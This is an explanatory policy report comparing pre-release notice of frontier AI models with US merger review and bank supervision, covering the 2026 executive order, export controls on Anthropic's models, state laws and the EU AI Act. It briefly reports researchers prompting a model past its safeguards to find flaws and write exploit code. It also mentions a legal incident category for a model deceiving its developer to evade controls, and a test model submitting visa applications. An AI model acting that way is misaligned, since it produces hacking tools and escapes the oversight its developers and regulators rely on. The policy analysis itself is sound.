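# Confidential advance notice of frontier AI model releases: what merger filings and bank supervision teach

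## How merger filings, bank examinations and model releases work

Advance notification is a duty, or a settled practice, of telling a government about an act before doing it. It gives the government some time to review the act but does not by itself require the government's permission. Merger control is the best-known American example. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), companies planning a large merger must file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), then wait before closing the deal. Bank supervision is much older and works differently. Government examiners follow a bank year after year, read its internal records and keep most of what they learn secret.

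A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A government may want to know about one before its developer releases it, but the developer will want to keep its plans and methods from competitors. Merging companies and banks have had the same worry for decades.

### A merger, from signing to closing

Before 1976, companies could close a merger before the FTC and DOJ had properly reviewed it. If the agencies then sued and won, the court often would not break up the merged company, and the lost competition continued to harm customers, according to the agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Antitrust lawyers call this the problem of having to "unscramble the eggs". ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that is critical of heavier filing duties, also uses the phrase in its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements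 to the Premerger Notification*. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act moved the government's review to before closing.

Only deals above a minimum value must be reported. That minimum rose to $133.9 million in February 2026, according to Covington's *FTC announces 2026 update of jurisdictional and fee thresholds* (2026), a law firm's notice. For some deals the size of the companies also matters, and the law exempts certain kinds of purchase, such as some real estate. If a deal must be reported, the buyer and seller normally each file a form with data on the transaction, their industry and their businesses. The waiting period then begins and usually lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a sale out of bankruptcy.

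While the waiting period runs, the two companies must keep operating separately. Taking control early is called gun-jumping. In one recent case, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the target had let the buyer's side run important parts of its daily operations before closing.

Staff at both agencies read the filing. If either agency wants to investigate, the two agree on which will do so, a step called clearance. The FTC outline of the process lists three options for the investigating agency at this stage. It can end the waiting period early, let it run out, or issue a second request, which demands much more material, including internal documents, business data and sometimes sworn testimony. After a second request, the companies may not close the deal until both have "substantially complied" and a further period, usually 30 days, has passed.

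Few deals receive a second request. Of the 1,944 transactions in fiscal year 2025 that could have drawn one, the FTC and DOJ assigned 189 to one agency or the other for an initial investigation and issued second requests in 41, or 2.1%. The agencies took enforcement action against 18 transactions, two of which the parties had not reported under the Act. Five of the 18 led to litigation and five to negotiated orders. The parties abandoned four and restructured another four after the DOJ raised concerns. Most of these cases were therefore resolved without a judge deciding them, though the prospect of litigation presumably had much to do with that.

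Cintas's 2026 agreement to buy UniFirst shows the whole sequence. Cintas, the largest American uniform-rental company, signed the $5.5 billion deal to buy its rival on March 11, according to Bloomberg's *Cintas to Buy Uniform Maker UniFirst in $5.5 Billion Deal* (2026). The companies filed, but in May Cintas withdrew its filing. Fortes (2026) reported that it planned to resubmit on May 12, which started a new waiting period running to June 11. Companies withdraw and refile to give the agency another 30 days, hoping to avoid a second request. Cintas and UniFirst still received one on June 11, the last day of the new period, according to MLex's *Cintas, UniFirst receive second request from US Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

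The companies finished producing the documents around the start of October. They certified compliance two months before the FTC and a group of states sued on December 2 (Robinson, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, 2026). The 30-day waiting period after compliance would have ended in early November, but the companies had agreed not to close before December 11 unless the FTC finished sooner. EconoTimes' *FTC, States Sue to Block Cintas’s Proposed $5.5 Billion UniFirst Acquisition* (2026) reported this agreement and the agencies' main allegation, that the two companies together take 51% of uniform-rental spending in the United States and Canada. Cintas disputes the case and says it will defend the deal. Both companies have accepted a temporary order against closing while the court considers the matter (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney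 General Ellison sues to block Cintas-UniFirst merger*, 2026).

The FTC sued almost nine months after the signing, and even then it needed a judge to block the merger. Until recently, it would typically have asked for a preliminary injunction and then tried the case before its own administrative tribunal. In 2026 it began to seek permanent injunctions directly in federal court, and on August 14 it won one against the German company Henkel's purchase of the adhesives brand Liquid Nails. The FTC described the result as marking its new approach.

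### A year of bank supervision

Unlike a merger filing, which starts and ends with an event, supervision of a large bank continues for as long as the bank exists. Three federal agencies share the work: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The Harvard law professor Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why written rules are not enough. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental agency measures what comes out of a chimney, so the rules rely on stand-ins such as minimum levels of capital. A bank can meet these and still be in danger, because outsiders cannot tell from its balance sheet how carefully it made its loans, and because it can take on new risks quickly. Supervisors therefore look inside the bank and use their judgement, and they can press it to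 change practices that break no rule.

The agencies assign each of the biggest banks a dedicated team that monitors it continuously. The teams work from the detailed financial statements that every bank files each quarter and from internal risk reports that large banks submit more often, some of them daily. Each team also meets often with its bank's managers and examines particular subjects during the year, such as how the bank approves commercial property loans or how it would cope with a rise in interest rates.

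Suppose examiners find during a spring examination that the bank's interest-rate model is unsound. They write this up as a finding, which the agencies usually call a "matter requiring attention", and send it to the bank's management and board. In it they describe the weakness and ask the bank to correct it, often by a set date. Under the rules on confidential supervisory information, the bank may not publish the finding and agency staff may not freely disclose it. Most such communications are not legally binding, Tarullo notes, but they are meant to change what the bank does and usually succeed.

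The examiners also assign ratings, usually once a year. The system for banks is called CAMELS, after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. The Federal Reserve rates large bank holding companies on a separate scale. A bank with a poor score pays higher deposit insurance premiums and may need the agency's consent to change its directors or senior managers. Federal law also allows a bank to share an owner with an investment bank only if its supervisors rate it well managed, which under CAMELS means an overall score of 1 or 2.

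If the bank leaves the spring finding uncorrected, the agency can take formal enforcement action by ordering the bank to stop an unsafe practice, removing officials in certain circumstances, or imposing fines. Congress added these intermediate powers mainly in 1966 and 1978. Before then, supervisors had mostly drastic powers. The OCC could close a national bank that broke the statute, and the FDIC could end a bank's deposit insurance, but either step might do more damage than the fault it punished, so the OCC often held back. This history seems relevant to designing a duty on AI developers, because a penalty too severe for ordinary breaches gives the regulator little leverage over them.

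### A frontier model, from training to release

A model is developed in several stages and can do useful or harmful things well before the last one, so no single moment corresponds to the closing of a merger.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer trains a very large neural network to predict text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this takes, is a common measure of a model's scale, and some laws use a threshold such as 10^26 operations to decide which models they cover. The pretrained model has broad abilities but is awkward to use.

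Later tuning, called post-training, turns the pretrained model into a product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks where a program or another model scores the result. They also connect it to tools such as a web browser, teach it to refuse certain requests, and test it for dangerous abilities. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage, so a test at the end of pretraining may miss what the finished system can do.

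Internal use often begins during tuning. Employees use the model to write code, run experiments and help develop its successor. Next, trusted partners may get access: outside testers, security firms, selected customers, or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. General release comes last, and it can be months after training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and during those seven months the public did not know what the model could do.

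General release takes two forms. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account, add a filter, or withdraw the model. With published weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, and retrain it. Retraining a model to remove its learned refusals generally takes far less effort than building it did. The developer cannot see most of this use or recall the copies.

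Even restricted sharing of weights can end in publication. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Such a release is harder to undo than a merger. A court can try to split a merged company, but it has no comparable way to retrieve a file from thousands of private computers. This reason for reviewing models before release is weaker for hosted models, because the developer can still switch them off, although doing so does not undo harm that has already occurred.

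After release, developers keep retuning hosted models, giving them new tools and letting them work for longer on each request, sometimes under the same product name. A change large enough to warrant a new report is called a substantial modification, and where to draw that line is far less obvious than it is for a merger.

### Notification, review, approval and licensing

People often use these four words loosely, but the differences matter a lot to a developer with a launch date. The most useful way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the government does nothing.

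Under notification, as in an ordinary HSR filing, the filer tells the government and may then go ahead, either immediately or after a fixed wait. About nine in ten eligible deals in fiscal year 2025 never went to either agency for investigation, and their filers only had to submit a form, pay a fee and wait.

Review means that officials examine an act and form a view of it, but review alone does not let them block it. The FTC reviewed a private equity firm's plan to buy Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, and sued in March 2025 to stop it. The court ruled against the agency, but the review did change the deal, because the companies had meanwhile agreed to sell part of the overlapping business. Review can also be voluntary, as it is for new AI models under Executive Order 14409.

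Approval reverses the default, so the act may not proceed until the government consents. Two banks that want to merge need the consent of a banking agency, which can refuse because of doubts about their management or about financial stability, even if the merger raises no competition concerns. Tarullo observes that banks may deal with supervisors' complaints much more diligently when they have a merger application pending. This makes approval attractive to regulators, but it also gives companies reason to fear it, because the agency can use the wait to obtain changes that have little to do with the application.

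Under a licensing system, a company needs a licence to carry on an activity and must keep meeting its conditions. National banks have worked this way since the 1860s. The OCC grants their charters, and under the original statute it could put a bank that broke the conditions into receivership. With licensing for AI, a regulator would decide whether a company may develop frontier models at all, whereas with an approval system it would decide on each model.

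Real systems mix these forms of oversight. The HSR Act requires notification and a waiting period, allows for review, and leaves the final decision to a court. A bank holds a licence, needs approval for some acts and is under continuous review. Calling an AI proposal "notification" therefore explains little about how it would work until some practical questions are answered.

The first question is who must file, and whether the test should be training compute, measured ability or company size. The second is what they must report, which could range from a model's name and launch date to full test results. The third is when the duty applies. This is harder to settle for models than for mergers, because the duty could apply at the end of training, the first internal use, the first partner's access, general release or each later modification. The fourth is who may see the filing, inside and outside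 government. Some companies will cheat by filing late, leaving things out or arranging their releases to fall outside the definition, so the law needs a way to catch them. Government also needs people with enough skill and time to read the filings and act on them before the waiting period ends.

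## The voluntary federal review of new models in 2026

The federal government has so far dealt with these questions without a statute. Some developers were already letting federal testers try new models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order offering developers a voluntary review. Within four weeks, his administration had forced one company's models offline and delayed another company's launch.

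### The testing agreements

The earliest arrangement is a set of agreements between individual developers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first. Their agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public disclosure of the tests.

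Commerce announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Meta had still not joined the reviews in late June, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

By then officials wanted something broader. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so disruptive that it allowed only a handful of organisations to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which raised worries about hacking. In early May some officials favoured a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release. The order Trump signed a month later roughly followed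 that plan.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3, which covers new models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to write a test and a procedure. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the group.

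Under section 3(a), officials must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. A company planning a merger can look up the minimum deal value to see whether it may have to file, but an AI developer cannot check in the same way whether its model is covered, because the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

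Section 3(b) partly makes up for the secrecy by letting a developer ask, while a model is still under development, whether it will count as covered. If it will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order, this period comes before even a limited release to outside partners, but press accounts have often described it as 30 days before public release, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* did. Developers and officials are also supposed to choose those partners together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

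The 30-day period is a maximum, and its end triggers nothing under the order. Officials cannot extend it with anything like the second request used in merger review, and the developer has no duty to wait. Section 3(b) also sets no limit on internal use, so a company's employees could work with a model for months before the government saw it.

The government's access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which Trump left officials to write. The order contains no penalty for a leak and no exemption from public-records law, and section 5 rules out any right a company could enforce against the government in court. To protect its trade secrets, a developer would therefore have to rely on whatever terms the agencies later offered and any protection it already had under other laws.

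Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute behind it, and the order invokes none. However, this disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which it used ten days later.

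OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order (Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

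### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking, and Mythos 5 has fewer of these protections.

The government had seen Fable 5 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers in the preceding weeks to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

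At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on exporting civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

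The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. If this is right, the technique gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the administration maintained that the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

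Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but its users were few and the government knew who they were.

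On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, announcing the decision in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to the terms in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

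Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have access, and on 9 July Quartz (2026) described the model as limited to a narrow set of American organisations. Officials thus seem to have kept some influence over who could use it after the licence requirement ended.

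Anthropic also offered the government more than the executive order asks for. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this applies after release, when the order's 30 days have ended.

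Lutnick's order took effect immediately and without court action, unlike the FTC's challenge to the Cintas deal. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). HSF Kramer describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued.

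### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month before its planned release in late June, and expected that it might have to stagger the launch. Under the terms described in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), officials had to approve each customer and limited the first group to around 20 partners, which OpenAI had not expected.

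The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI described it more mildly, as a preview at the government's request for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI only told officials who the customers were, which is notification, or waited for officials to accept them, which is approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had been planning an open launch that day. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and developers.

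On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. The public waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had intended. That delay is short by the standards of a contested merger, and OpenAI could use the time to test the model further with its partners.

Still, the process did not follow the executive order. Section 3 provides for officials to see a model before trusted partners do and to help choose those partners, but it gives them no role in deciding when general release may begin. The agencies were still writing the threshold and the framework in June, so OpenAI had no settled test to meet. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That is accurate in that nobody had sent OpenAI a legal order, but it agreed to the limits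 exactly two weeks after Commerce had shown its power over a competitor.

### The framework that the White House kept private

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been complete by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials took invited companies through the document, but the White House chose not to publish it. The order classifies the cyber benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework. The official explained the decision by saying that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

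Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people briefed at the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, but no single office would be in charge, whereas one agency leads a merger review after clearance.

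Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. This makes sense for testing because later tuning can add so much. But it leaves less time to fix anything the testers find, and the developer may already have committed to a launch date.

Excluding open models, whose weights are published, is harder to justify on safety grounds because their developers could not withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Administration officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering whether to extend the framework to open models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). Secrecy may further reduce participation. Semafor reported that some people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about the terms.

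The position of other governments is unclear too. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, alongside American officials. Axios's sources could not say whether a foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the framework leaves open. US officials have reportedly asked for American testers to see new models before the British institute does. If the institute counted as a trusted partner, the order's wording would already put American testers first, because it places federal access before any partner's.

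### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The administration presented it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them, and the vice president praised that approach at the event (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The six companies that signed are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to Commerce's testing in May, did not sign.

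The accord set no dates for its four commitments. The companies agreed the dates with the administration in early December, and the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

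None of these deadlines concerns notice of a particular model. They are more like bank supervision. The big difference is that each developer hires its own auditor under the accord, while a bank cannot choose or replace its examiners.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the administration task force that negotiated the dates. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

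Michael is responsible for a reporting system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The government would learn of incidents through such a system, including some before release, but the system alone would not provide advance notice of new models.

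### What is voluntary, and what stands behind it

As of early December 2026, a developer can still decline to join the testing agreements, the framework and the accord. None of them makes it illegal to release a model that the government has not seen. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding.

Several critics nonetheless describe the whole arrangement as licensing in practice, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The latter treats the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. The description fits GPT-5.6 fairly well, since OpenAI waited for officials to agree before launching. It fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic launched that model after government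 testing and without any known objection. The government intervened three days later, which was more like recalling a product than refusing a licence.

HSF Kramer advises that staying out of the review carries significant risk because of the threat of sudden export controls, and that negotiating may work better than suing. But taking part in pre-release testing did not protect Anthropic from such controls. The pressure is therefore likely to make developers address whatever worries officials at the time, whether or not it appears in the order or the framework. For Anthropic the pressure is now fairly explicit, because Lutnick made the return of its models depend on commitments covering future ones, and he can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those commitments.

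The companies also have other business with the same administration. Anthropic has been fighting the Defense Department in court since the department labelled it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. OpenAI was discussing a possible government equity stake when GPT-5.6 launched, according to Quartz. There is no public evidence that either matter decided how officials treated the models, but outsiders have little means of ruling it out because officials have published no criteria.

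Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose, and they could become less effective. Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals, and American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer able to check these could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans, who might include some of the people the government was worried about. Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

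## Reporting duties in statutes and bills

Congress has not passed the kind of statute that Anthropic wants, but governments have been writing reporting duties for frontier developers since 2023. California's law is in force, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own law. Few of these duties amount to advance notification. In all three states, a developer must publish a report on a new model but may do so on the day of release. The EU duty can arise much earlier, while the model is still in training, but the notice can include little about what the model can do. Of two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026, one would give the NSA access to a model three weeks before release, and the other would mostly follow the states.

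### The 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first federal attempt at a reporting duty. It covered companies training, or intending to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training, who held the model weights, what measures protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The government would therefore hear of a model long before release, but the developer did not have to wait for a response.

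Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have turned this into quarterly reporting, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, traces the compute thresholds in later American bills back to the order's threshold, and all three state laws use 10^26 operations.

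### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. When the governor signed it, DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, even when the developer is building on an earlier model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

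The most relevant duty here is the transparency report, which a developer must publish on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in the model card it would probably have published anyway. The state has no right to see any of it before it is published.

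Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers without publishing anything. A limited release to partners who use the model in their work, such as the release of Mythos Preview in April, appears to count as deployment.

Every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary might alert the state to an unreleased model, but it need not list such models or give launch dates. A developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule simply by informing the office in writing.

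A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third kind is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under this definition, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the method Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

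California's attorney general can sue only large frontier developers for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Large developers can also incur it by breaking their own "frontier AI framework", a document they must publish on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers also have a duty to publish, but they face no fine under the same section if they fail to do so.

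It is too early to judge how well SB 53 works. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and government checks the claims. The report treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It adds that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

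New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The act copies much of SB 53, including the compute and $500 million thresholds and a transparency report due no later than deployment, but it requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours. A large developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

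The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. The developers will pay its costs and must also register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified text of that part of the law, forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and lasts two years unless ownership of the model or other details change. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement somewhat resembles licensing, though the law gives the office no express power to refuse a statement. Because each statement covers the company rather than a particular model, New York can use the register to find out which companies to call, but not to learn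 that a new model is coming.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its extra duties also fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it requires public transparency reports for new frontier models (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)). Large developers must also retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this requirement a first for a US state AI law.

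In Illinois, the requirement to file a disclosure with the state and the protection for whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties have the same $1 million and $3 million limits as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

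Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together have created a national standard in practice, because the developers they cover operate nationwide. That seems right for transparency reports, since one published document can satisfy all three laws. It is less true of incident reports, which developers will have to file by different deadlines in different states.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models and a wider range of harms than any US state law.

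Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the compute threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so they can often tell before a run ends that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission should therefore often hear of a model months before its release. However, the notice only has to show that the model has met the threshold. The provider may also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and it does not have to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing it.

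The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission's power to fine providers of these models began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply.

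Under the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, the Commission receives more detail than the Article 52 notice provides, but only at about the time of release. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to write a "model report" before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company found, what it did about them, and why it considers release justified. The company must give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, though a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it first sends an interim version.

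### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, included S. 5061 in a package of AI proposals he announced on 21 July 2026. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the package would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release. Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to take part.

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It has no threshold for compute or revenue. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop the tests for this performance. Several agencies, including the NSA and the Treasury, would choose members, and the Commerce Secretary would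 add outside experts, some of them from AI developers. The words "could be modified" might extend the bill to many models, because a developer can train a fairly ordinary model to specialize in a dangerous task.

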